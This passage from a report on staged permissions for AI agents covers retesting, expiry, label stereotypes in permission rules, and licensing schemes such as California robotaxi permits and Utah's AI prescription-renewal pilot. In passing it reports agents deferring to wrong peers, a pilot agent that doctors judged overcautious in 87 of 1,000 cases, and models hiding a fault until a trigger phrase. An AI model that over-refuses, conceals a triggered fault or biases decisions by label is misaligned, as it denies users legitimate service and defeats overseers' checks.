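| Loss of a critical control | The shop removes the one-day hold |
| A new accountable owner | The manager who supervised it leaves |
| New routes for delegation | It can now pass work to the courier's agent |
| A change to the model or harness that could alter tested behaviour | The vendor installs a new model |

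An agent's permission depends partly on having an owner who knows how to stop it, so a change of owner matters even though, unlike a change of model, it leaves the agent's behaviour the same. When a manager leaves, the shop may not need to repeat 500 refunds, but it does need to confirm that her replacement can answer an alert and cancel a bad payment.

Hsu and colleagues want a Profile to separate changes that void it, changes that need partial retesting and changes that have no effect on it, but they list how to tell these apart as an open research question. A new date calculator might require only the tests on return deadlines, whereas a new model could change any part of the agent's behaviour. When in doubt, the shop should retest more, because small updates can have effects that aren't in their descriptions.

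They also suggest that a Profile should end automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information. This is safer for a busy company than relying only on an invalidation list, which leaves a permission in place after any change that nobody records.

A monthly retest of 500 refunds costs the shop a reasonable £1,000, compared with £12,000 for checking every refund for 30 days. When the permission expires, it should fall to "act after approval" so that customers still get their money. It also helps to set the expiry for a quiet day. If the permission expired on the Monday after Christmas, staff would have to approve refunds in the busiest week of the year.

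Monthly expiry causes more trouble for rare actions. The national chain makes about 33 changes to suppliers' bank details a month. Even with the bank's hold on first payments, it needed 750 apparently clean cases before its agent could act alone. Collecting that many would take almost two years, and the evidence would expire long before then. The chain could carry old results forward while nothing relevant changed, but something almost certainly would change in that time. Staff approval for changes to bank details therefore has to be permanent, rather than a stage the agent is expected to leave.

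### How agents differ from trainees

A vendor may raise its refund agent's permissions in 100 shops on the same afternoon, whereas a road authority adds only one driver with each licence it grants. If a fault made 10% of refunds wrong and cost each shop £2,000 a day, the 100 shops would lose £200,000 a day. The vendor could start with five shops, where the same fault would cost £10,000 a day, and wait for their results before raising the agent's permissions in the rest.

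A driver is the same person the day after passing the test, but a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight while keeping its name, login and good record. One safeguard is to run the new version beside the old one for a few days. If the agent handles refunds, for example, both versions would decide every refund, but only the old one could pay. Staff would examine the cases where the two disagreed. They should also check some cases where the versions agreed, because both may make the same mistake.

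The largest difference is that a teenager can learn from six months of driving, while a model doesn't normally change through use. An agent with no memory of its earlier cases may be no better after 50,000 refunds than it was after the first. A supervised stage lets the shop measure such an agent's ability but doesn't improve it, so the shop can shorten the stage by running many of the cases overnight.

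Weber and Taneja design their agent to learn by storing each correction and looking up relevant ones in later cases. Enough corrections can eventually be used to retrain the model. Their improvement condition makes more sense for an agent that learns, but every stored correction slightly changes the agent that earned the permission, and retraining could void its Profile. Corrections can also be wrong. If the clerk who reviews refunds has misread the returns policy, the agent may repeat her mistake in every similar case.

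## Finding and removing stereotypes in permission rules

Suppose the national chain's purchasing policy contains the rule "no open-weight model may issue refunds". An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The manager who wrote the rule may have had a good reason; perhaps a supplier had removed a model's safeguards. But the rule also excludes an agent that has decided hundreds of refunds correctly under supervision, and nobody at the chain has to check that record before rejecting it.

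The chain is using open weights as a proxy, an easily observed trait that stands in for the ability or risk that matters. Proxies save work, and a busy company needs them. The proxy becomes a stereotype when the chain applies the belief behind it to an agent and ignores the evidence about that agent. Favorable beliefs can be stereotypes too, as when a chain lets every agent from a famous vendor issue refunds, whatever the evidence about each one.

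| Label | Unfavourable assumption | Favourable assumption | What to check instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A start-up's agent is careless | A famous vendor's agent is safe | Results on the retailer's own refunds |
| Country of origin | A foreign model leaks data | A domestic model doesn't | Where the model runs, who receives its data, who can update it |
| Open weights | Somebody has removed the safeguards | Anyone can inspect it, so somebody has | Which version is running and what controls surround it |
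| Model size | A small model makes more mistakes | A large model is reliable | Error rate, and consistency on repeated cases |
| Human-like name or manner | A blunt agent is incompetent | "Emma", who apologises so nicely, has read the order | Whether the decision changes when only the scan changes |
| Deployer's size, nationality or sector | A small shop can't supervise an agent | A bank must have good controls | A recent rollback drill |
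| User's inferred age or language | A customer who writes broken English is a fraudster | A fluent, polite customer is honest | The order record and the courier's scan |

Some of these labels reflect a real fact, but the retailer could usually check that fact directly. A foreign model that runs on the retailer's own servers with no outside connection can't send customer data abroad, while a vendor-hosted domestic model might pass data through several countries. Size is a weaker proxy for consistency than it sounds, since smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones in the 2026 reliability tests.

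In the last row, unlike in the others, the agent itself may apply the label. If it guesses from a customer's spelling that he is a child, or from his grammar that he is a thief, it may send his refund to the slow queue. The Mental Capacity Act bars assessors from making unjustified assumptions about a person's age or appearance, and the retailer could hold its agent to a similar rule.

### Who pays for a stereotype

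An unfavourable stereotype mostly harms deployers and users. If the small shop's agent gets 1% of refunds wrong but must wait for approval because of its label, the shop spends £400 a day on checks that save £160. The vendor may lose the sale, and customers wait for refunds the agent would have paid correctly at once.

A favourable stereotype is more likely to harm safety than an unfavourable one. Staff who trust the vendor may take weeks to notice that its agent is paying bad refunds. But an unfavourable stereotype can also harm safety, because it can lead a company to choose the worse of two agents, or reviewers to spend time checking a good agent instead of a bad one. The aim is to match trust in an agent to its true capabilities, which Tomašev and colleagues call "trust calibration".

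An unfair restriction could also wrong the agent, but only if the agent has interests that the restriction sets back, and people disagree about whether any AI system has interests. Even if an agent did, they might not include being allowed to issue refunds. A retailer doesn't need to settle this question before doing an audit, because the harms to customers, vendors and shops are enough to justify one. It should also be wary of a vendor who complains of "discrimination against AI" to get a permission that its agent's test results don't support.

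### Evidence that labels change judgments

Language models can judge the same words differently depending on who they are told wrote them. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The same four models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others gave a source that was often false.

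Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the average score DeepSeek Reasoner gave by about 6 points, and by about 24 points on international relations, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese developer. Its score for one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Grok 2 scored a call for universal healthcare at 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was American.

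Germani and Spitale think the models were scoring how well each statement fitted the views they expected from that source. If so, the models were stereotyping rather than favouring a side. Most labels mattered much less. Describing the author as a person or as a language model moved the average score by less than one point. Still, a retailer that uses a model to mark vendors' written answers should delete the vendor's name and country first, since this takes almost no effort.

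A label can also change how much people say they trust an AI system, though their behaviour may not change. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Some were told it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and others that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

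Before the debate, people trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot less as a social partner but expected it to work just as well. Afterwards, both groups had shifted their opinions by similar amounts. A shop's staff might likewise say in a survey that they distrust a foreign agent, then approve whatever it proposes. An auditor should therefore check approvals as well as opinions.

### Agents that sort themselves by label

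Labels also affect how agents treat one another, which matters if the refund agent trusts what a courier's agent tells it. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which 9 to 25 agents, from up to five families of open-weight models, had to agree on something. In one game, they had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. Each round, every agent voted and messaged two others of its choice. No agent had anything to gain from favouring its own family.

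When labels showed each agent's model family, the agents split into factions by family. This happened in all 24 configurations with visible labels and in none of the 12 without. The agents also split when the labels were false, and when the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral. On average, groups with visible labels generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

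Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the coordinating software keeps a record of them for routing and audits. The same division makes sense for permission reviews. The security team needs to know who built an agent when it checks who can update it, but the clerk who scores the agent's refunds doesn't.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) measured how often 12 open-weight models gave up their own answer to follow a wrong one on nine tasks. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models followed them 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the participants belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

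The groups were humans and AI systems, different model families, or "blue" and "green". The meaningless colours produced the strongest distrust of outsiders. Favouritism towards a model's own family was not statistically significant, although models followed other families less. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects.

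Distrust of outsiders looks helpful in these results only because the outsiders were always wrong. A model that distrusts other groups would also ignore a correct warning. In one variation, the model's own group gave the wrong answer and a single participant from the other group gave the right one. The model followed its own group 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody dissented.

Agents can judge their peers better when they have a record of their past answers. According to *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most of the models tested could use such a record to pick the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On a harder set, the small models picked correctly only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

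### Ratings of trainee doctors

Staged permissions depend on supervisors' ratings, so it matters whether supervisors rate people fairly. American hospitals rate trainee doctors' skills on "milestones", which are scales from 1 to 5. An analysis of 33,456 ratings of 359 trainees in eight emergency medicine programmes from 2013 to 2015 found that men and women began at about the same level. By graduation the men scored about 0.15 levels higher, equivalent to three to four months' training. Ratings by male and female supervisors showed the same pattern.

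The gap was much smaller in national data. *Comparison of Male and Female Resident Milestone Assessments* (Santen, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2020) covered all 1,363 emergency medicine trainees in 125 programmes. At graduation, men scored higher on four of 22 skills, by 0.048 to 0.074 levels. Committees gave the national ratings, whereas individual supervisors gave the earlier ones straight after watching a trainee. Committees may have evened out individual bias, or the eight programmes may have been unusual, but we can't tell which from these two studies.

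Results from other specialties and designs are mixed:

- In internal medicine, women's scores levelled off after the second year while men's mostly kept rising, according to *Association of Gender With Learner Assessment in Graduate Medical Education*.
- In anaesthesia, both male and female supervisors gave higher scores to second-year women, according to *Impact of faculty and resident gender on milestone evaluations in anesthesiology residency*.
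- *Beyond the Scores* had 18 supervisors rate male- and female-presenting trainees on seven assessments. Only one differed significantly, and there the man scored lower.

A gap in ratings doesn't prove bias, since the trainees may have performed differently, perhaps because some had better mentors or more practice. Researchers can't easily rule this out, because they would have to show a supervisor the same doctor twice with a different gender. A retailer can show its reviewers the same 50 refund decisions under two vendors' names, so it should be able to get a clearer answer about bias among its own staff than researchers have about hospitals.

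The findings apply less well to AI permissions than the method does. Ratings of women in hospitals are not evidence that anyone underrates open-weight models. The studies of AI labels measured persuasion, agreement with opinions, quiz answers and choices in voting games, but none asked participants to grant a permission. They make it plausible that a vendor's name affects a permission decision, but a retailer can't use them to predict the size or direction of the effect.

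### Why a mistaken rule can survive for years

A wrong belief about an agent ought to fade as evidence comes in. A permission rule can stop the evidence from arriving:

1. The chain assumes that open-weight agents get 5% of refunds wrong. That is above its 2.5% limit, so it bars them.
2. A barred agent issues no refunds and therefore builds up no record.
3. A year later, a manager reviews the rule. The approved agent has handled 730,000 refunds, and the barred one has handled none.
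4. She renews the rule because the barred agent has no track record.

Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, using "labels" to mean recorded outcomes. In bail decisions, for example, a court finds out whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if a judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to the data, which come from the same decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

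A favourable stereotype can survive in a similar way. Two agents might each issue 200 refunds a day and get 1% of them wrong. If staff check all of the distrusted agent's refunds but only 20 a day of the trusted agent's, they will find about ten times as many errors from the distrusted agent. The trusted agent's record then looks better, which seems to justify checking it less.

The problem is easier to solve for software than for defendants. A judge has to release a defendant to see what he does, but the chain can run the barred agent in the background without letting it pay, as it might with a new version, and compare its decisions with those of staff. Someone still has to be assigned to run the trial, and it won't show how customers respond to the agent, since fraudsters, for example, have no reason to study an agent that can't pay them.

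### When low expectations come true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) describes a different trap, in which an initially mistaken belief becomes accurate. The model has two groups of workers who start out identical. A worker can do the better job only after putting in the effort to qualify, for instance by studying. Employers can't see who has done this and see only the worker's group and an imperfect test score, θ.

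An employer gives a worker the better job if

r ≥ φ(θ) × (1 − π)/π

Here π is the share of the worker's group that the employer believes is qualified, and r is the gain from a good appointment divided by the loss from a bad one. φ(θ) is how likely an unqualified worker is to get the score θ, divided by how likely a qualified worker is to get it, so it falls as the score rises. If π is low, (1 − π)/π is high, and the worker needs a better score to get the job.

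Workers pay to become qualified only if doing so raises their chance of getting the better job enough to justify the cost. If the pass mark is so strict that even qualified workers usually fail, fewer workers become qualified. The employer then finds that few people in the group are qualified, just as it believed.

In an example with invented figures, two groups each contain 100 vendors, and approval to issue refunds is worth £100,000 to each vendor. Preparing an agent properly costs a vendor anywhere from almost nothing to £100,000, with vendors spread evenly across that range. Buyers trust one group more than the other.

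| | Trusted group | Distrusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that buyers believe are well prepared | 60% | 18% |
| Chance that a well-prepared agent passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a badly prepared agent passes | 20% | 2% |
| Value of preparing to a vendor | £60,000 | £18,000 |
| Vendors that prepare | 60 | 18 |
| Share of approved agents that are well prepared | 86% | 69% |

The buyers are right about both groups, although the groups originally differed only in what buyers believed about them. The last row is especially misleading, because a buyer who looked only at that row might make the test even stricter. The approved agents from the distrusted group are worse on average, even after a much stricter test, because so few good ones applied.

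The agent can't be discouraged in this way, but its vendor and deployer can, because they decide whether to invest in its abilities. If a vendor never lets small shops switch on unsupervised refunds, a small shop has little reason to pay £900 for a rollback drill. Too much trust can also discourage investment. In the model, preparing has no benefit when everyone passes. Similarly, a famous vendor whose agents are always approved has less reason to spend money on testing them.

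Even so, the trap should be weaker for agents than for workers, because it depends on employers being unable to see the investment. A buyer can observe a drill, and it can run 500 test refunds on the agent it is about to use. If the buyer bases its decision on those results and tells vendors so in advance, every vendor benefits from preparing, whatever its group.

The size of the buyer matters too. Coate and Loury find that no single employer can break the pattern when workers don't know which employer they will meet, because one employer's pass mark hardly affects their decision to study. A small shop is in that position, but a national chain or a large bank is not, because a vendor might prepare an agent just to win its business. Coate and Loury add in a footnote that an employer who understood its effect on its own workers would try different standards to test its beliefs.

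Lowering the pass mark for the distrusted group can backfire. Coate and Loury show that if a regulator requires equal rates of promotion, employers who still expect little of a group may promote its members too easily, which again gives them little reason to become qualified. In other conditions, the same policy eliminates the stereotype. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) found that subsidies for hiring disfavoured workers practically eliminated discrimination in a laboratory labour market. Whether such a gain outlasts the subsidy is a harder question. A chain would do better to pay for a small vendor's trial than to excuse the vendor from the test.

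### When a category is worth counting

The best defence of judging agents by category is that a new agent has no record, so a company often has no other information about it. The record of similar agents is better than a guess. A company that ignored that record would treat an agent from a vendor with five recent breaches exactly like one from a vendor with none, which would be careless and possibly unfair to customers.

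The answer is to let the category decide where an agent starts and the agent's own results decide where it goes. Suppose open-weight refund agents have had an average failure rate of 5%, and the shop treats that history as worth 40 cases. It is then as if the new agent had already failed in two cases out of 40. If the agent goes on to handle 400 refunds under supervision and gets four wrong, the estimate becomes

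(2 + 4)/(40 + 400) = 6/440, or about 1.4%

The category now makes up 40 of the 440 cases, or 9% of the evidence. The estimate leaves only about a 4% chance that the true rate is above the 2.5% limit. If the shop never lets the agent handle a refund, the estimate stays at 5%.

The next table compares this agent with one from a trusted vendor, whose agents have had an average failure rate of 0.5%. Both agents get 1% of their refunds wrong, and the shop gives each category the weight of 40 cases.

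| Refunds handled | Failures | Estimate, distrusted category | Estimate, trusted category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the gap is gone after 400 refunds, which the shop handles in two days. The distrusted agent looks acceptable after 100 refunds, but its true error rate could still plausibly be 4% at that point. If staff notice only 80% of errors, the estimated rate rises to 1.6% and the chance that the agent is over the limit rises to about 8%, so the shop should extend the trial.

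Much depends on the figure of 40, which should reflect how much agents in the category differ from one another. Treating the category's history as worth 40 cases assumes that nine in ten of these agents have failure rates between about 1% and 12%, which is a wide range. If the agents were nearly identical, the category's history should count for more.

A manager who treated it as worth 4,000 cases would still estimate 4.6% after the same 400 refunds. In these terms, a stereotype is a starting belief held so strongly that evidence hardly changes it. People may tend to reason this way without noticing. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which users changed their expectations of AI systems only cautiously from task to task, so their first impressions could have a lasting effect on what they delegated.

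The method may not work for very rare actions. A small shop's agent would never change suppliers' bank details often enough to build a record that outweighs the category, so staff should keep approving those changes. A clean sample also doesn't rule out a deliberately hidden fault, such as a model that behaves well until it reads a particular phrase. If the retailer has specific evidence that a vendor hides such faults, it can reasonably refuse the vendor's agents however well they score, but the vendor's nationality alone doesn't count as such evidence.

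### How to audit the rules

The most direct test is to change the label and keep the evidence the same. A bank that approves agents could take 100 old applications, make two copies of each that differ only in the vendor's name and country, and give the two copies to different reviewers. If they approved 70 under one name and 55 under the other, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28. With only 20 applications, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. A small shop choosing between three agents can hide the agents' names while scoring them.

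The swap must not change the relevant facts. Changing "open weights" to "hosted by the vendor" also changes who can update the model, so a reviewer might have good reason to decide differently. The bank should state in both copies who controls updates and change only the label. The functional test that rewords the same return can also show whether the agent treats less fluent customers worse.

The auditor should also compare error rates among agents at the same permission tier. If agents from small vendors make half as many mistakes as other agents with the same permission, they may have had to meet a higher standard to get it. A higher error rate is harder to interpret, because a group can face a stricter test and still do worse on average, as in the example of the two groups of vendors. Comparing agents that only just passed is more informative, since their results show what standard the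 reviewers actually applied. Staff must also check the same share of each agent's work, or the agent they watch most closely will seem to make the most mistakes.

Neither comparison covers agents that the company has barred completely, so it needs to test those in limited trials. The shop could let a barred agent handle 400 refunds over a few weeks, with staff approving each one. The checks would cost £800. If the agent really did get 5% wrong, staff would catch about 16 of the 20 errors, and the other four would cost £400. If it got 1% wrong, letting it act alone afterwards would save the shop £240 a day compared with checking everything. A company with many barred agents should pick some at random for trials, because a manager may choose only those she already likes.

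Rejected vendors and deployers need reasons they can act on. A reason such as "Your agent paid two refunds to a stranger's card in 500 tests" shows a vendor what to fix, while "Insufficient trust" identifies no fault and gives nobody a way to discover that the reviewer relied on a label. The reasons needn't include every fraud check, since a thief could use that information too. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide any appeal by a set deadline and be able to order a new test. Customers also need a way to appeal to a person if the agent refuses or delays their refund.

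Finally, every rule that mentions a category should come up for review after a set period, perhaps six months, and lapse unless someone produces new evidence for it. The manager who barred open-weight models may have been right about the ones she had seen, but vendors will have replaced many of those by then. A lack of successful refunds from such agents shouldn't count as new evidence if the rule itself prevented those refunds.

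## Official permits for automated systems and proposals to license agents

A retailer may have no right to grant its agent some permissions, even after testing the agent thoroughly and auditing its rules for stereotypes. If the national chain opens an online pharmacy, its agent may apologise for a late delivery but may not renew a prescription, however well it scores in tests, because the law reserves that act for licensed people.

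A deployer's judgement is also a poor safeguard when strangers bear the harm. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a driverless car and cannot inspect its brakes or software. Even willing customers may not be able to check a company's claims. They can see whether a refund arrived, but not whether a medical agent is right 99% of the time. An agent that issues refunds needs no special permit because its mistakes are small and visible, and the customer can claim the money afterwards.

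### California's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for self-driving cars, in sequence. The first lets a company test its cars with a trained driver in the seat. The second allows tests with nobody in the seat, provided the company has a remote link to each car and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars. The third lets the public use the cars on the roads and in the conditions that the company has specified and the DMV has accepted. A company also needs permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides.

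The first robotaxi companies got these permits under rules that set no minimum mileage. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks before a company could move up a stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out a crash rate above one in about 17,000 miles. That distance is little more than an average American drives in a year, so a car could meet the requirement and still be much worse than a human driver. The minimum can keep out very unsafe systems, but the DMV also has to rely on other evidence and on how the vehicles perform after it grants the permit.

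In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use. It left the permit for testing with a driver in place, in effect moving Cruise down to a lower level of permission.

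The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise left out the dragging when it first presented the crash, and that officials learned of it from another agency. Cruise disputed this account. A regulator that depends on a company's own video can miss the most important few seconds, so its power to demand records matters as much as the test a company must pass to get a permit.

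The 2025 proposal would also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, speed, area or weather conditions without suspending the company. Regulators may act sooner if they have a milder option than closing a business. The small shop did something similar during the fraud spike, when it required approval for refunds but let the agent keep drafting replies.

### How European drone rules combine risks

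European drone rules depend on how a drone is flown as well as on the drone itself. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/947, a light drone that stays low and within its pilot's sight usually needs no authorisation. Riskier flights need authorisation, and the operator normally applies to the national aviation authority with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The figures here follow SORA version 2.5.

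Suppose a company wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight to inspect a power line. The drone is two metres across and can fly at 30 metres a second. The countryside below has about 300 people per square kilometre.

1. **Ground risk.** The drone's size and speed and the number of people below give a ground risk class of 5.
2. **Safeguards.** A parachute reduces the force of a crash. If the operator can support that claim with adequate evidence, the class falls to 4.
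3. **Air risk.** The drone stays below 150 metres in uncontrolled rural airspace, where it is unlikely to meet other aircraft. That puts it in air risk class b, on a scale from a to d.
4. **Assurance level.** A table combines ground class 4 and air class b into level III, on a scale from I to VI.

The level determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the link to the drone. It also determines how much proof the operator must provide. For low assurance, the operator's own declaration may be enough. Medium assurance generally requires supporting evidence, and high assurance generally requires a check by a competent third party.

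Without the parachute, the same flight would be at level IV. If the power line ran through controlled airspace near an airport, the air risk would rise to class c and the flight would be at level IV even with the parachute, because a parachute doesn't prevent a collision with an aeroplane and the table doesn't average the two risks.

A company could grade agents the same way. A daily cap on refunds reduces losses from wrong payments but doesn't stop the agent from emailing a customer's address to a stranger, so the cap shouldn't lower the overall grade if the leak is the worse danger. Agents are harder to grade than drones, however, because nobody can measure how an agent will respond to an unfamiliar email as reliably as an inspector can measure a drone's wingspan and count the people below.

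### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI agent do work reserved for a licensed profession. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an agent there that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The agent checks a national record of dispensed medicines and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

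In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 though it is titled a draft, Utah promises not to enforce certain professional rules for 12 months if Doctronic keeps to its safety plan. The state did not give the agent a medical licence. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again.

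Press reports in January 2026, including those by Becker's Hospital Review and Fortune (2026), said doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The signed agreement required doctors to review renewals in advance only for the first 250 patients overall, regardless of medication. The state has since adopted the stricter rule. According to the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

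| Phase in the original agreement | Cases | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, for every decision |
| 3 | All later cases | Afterwards, for 5% to 10% each month |

The change is an improvement because, under the original rule, most of the 250 patients could have been taking blood-pressure tablets and hardly any of them blood thinners, where a mistake can cause severe bleeding. If the groups are the nine classes in Doctronic's list of 192 medicines, doctors will now check 2,250 renewals in advance. But even if none of the 250 cases in a group led to serious harm, that would only rule out a rate of serious harm above 1.2%.

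Doctors long continued to check every renewal in the pilot, although it attracted attention as autonomous prescribing. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press report from July 2026, describes them as still doing so. The programme has grown. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three more companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

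### What 91% agreement measures

The state published results after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Agent's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
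| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information, such as laboratory results |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, finding the agent overcautious |

The 65 cases are the worrying ones because, without a reviewer, those patients would have received a renewal that a doctor wasn't ready to give, though this wouldn't necessarily have harmed them. About three months into the pilot, the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

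Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, gives a higher figure of 97% after a second review, but warns that agreement doesn't prove safety. One reason is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had collected. If the agent didn't ask about bleeding, a doctor reading its notes might approve the same bad renewal.

Doctors' disagreements with one another also limit how often they can be expected to agree with an agent. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that doctors agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with one another. That makes the 91% agreement rate look better, but it is a problem for stricter tests. In a similar pilot by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The first test allows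 four disagreements, so an agent with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass it about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% about 3% of the time. If two careful doctors disagree more often than the tests allow, a good agent will fail unless the reviewers start deferring to it.

To advance, a pilot that lets an agent start a new treatment needs at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. Nolla Health's agent, for example, may diagnose mild acne and prescribe certain creams, but two doctors must approve every prescription at first. If a patient has a severe reaction, the pilot returns to full review. It makes sense to count missed hard stops separately because they have a clear right answer, unlike a disagreement about a blood test.

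### Objections to the Utah pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), made up of doctors who advise on medical licences, complained in April that it learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the complaint. The state kept the pilot running and pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation.

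The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of three blood-thinning drugs. Doctronic has since lost permission to renew flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

Officials acknowledge in the memorandum that the agent's main handicap is that it may see only a record of dispensed drugs, not the patient's medical history, and that this history matters most in long-term illness. They still recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it. They cite an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot is meant to help. They also argue that pharmacists and online clinics already renew prescriptions with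 limited information. This is a fair defence of a cautious trial, but it would be a weak reason to stop reviewing the agent's work.

Liability has been another source of dispute. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Officials wanted both provisions removed for renewals under the pilot. The office now tells the public that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance or funds to cover it.

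Every renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name. In the original agreement, the state promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose name merely appears on the agent's renewals and who never deals with the patient, though patients could still sue. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's description of the professional standards for such doctors as "untouched".

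Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about who is responsible for an injury. TechTarget also reports that she warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic's proposal includes further training the system on clinical outcomes, so the agent in phase 3 may differ from the one that doctors checked in phase 1.

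Federal law is a further complication because Utah can waive only its own rules. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* article described in the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal and ethical?*, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen question whether the programme is lawful and effective. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, but this gives the programme less security than FDA approval would.

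### What the EU and Singapore grade

Unlike Utah's agreement, which covers one company and one task, the European Union's AI Act covers most of the economy and sorts systems mainly by use. It bans some uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It classifies others as high-risk, including many uses of AI to rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary refund agent would usually fall outside both groups.

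The Act has no permission tiers. An agent that recommends a job applicant and one that rejects her without review can both be high-risk. Autonomy still matters, though less exactly, because human oversight of a high-risk system must suit its risks, context and level of autonomy. The Act also has an exemption for some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work.

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so high-risk status usually doesn't require a government permit either. After a postponement in 2026, the high-risk duties will start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. So in late 2026, a company can't cite this part of the Act as proof that anyone has examined its agent.

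Singapore's 2026 framework from IMDA is closer to a permission scheme. IMDA asks companies to assess an agent's autonomy, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, and whether its actions are reversible, and then to limit its tools and access accordingly. But the framework is voluntary and has no permits or pass mark, so two companies could follow it in good faith and give the same agent different permissions.

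In guidance from April 2026, American bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their standard approach to managing the risks of models, as Hsu and colleagues point out. Other banking rules still apply, but examiners lack a shared way to describe what an agent may do.

### Proposals to certify or license agents

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" for AI agents. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate, which other agents could read before working with the certified agent.

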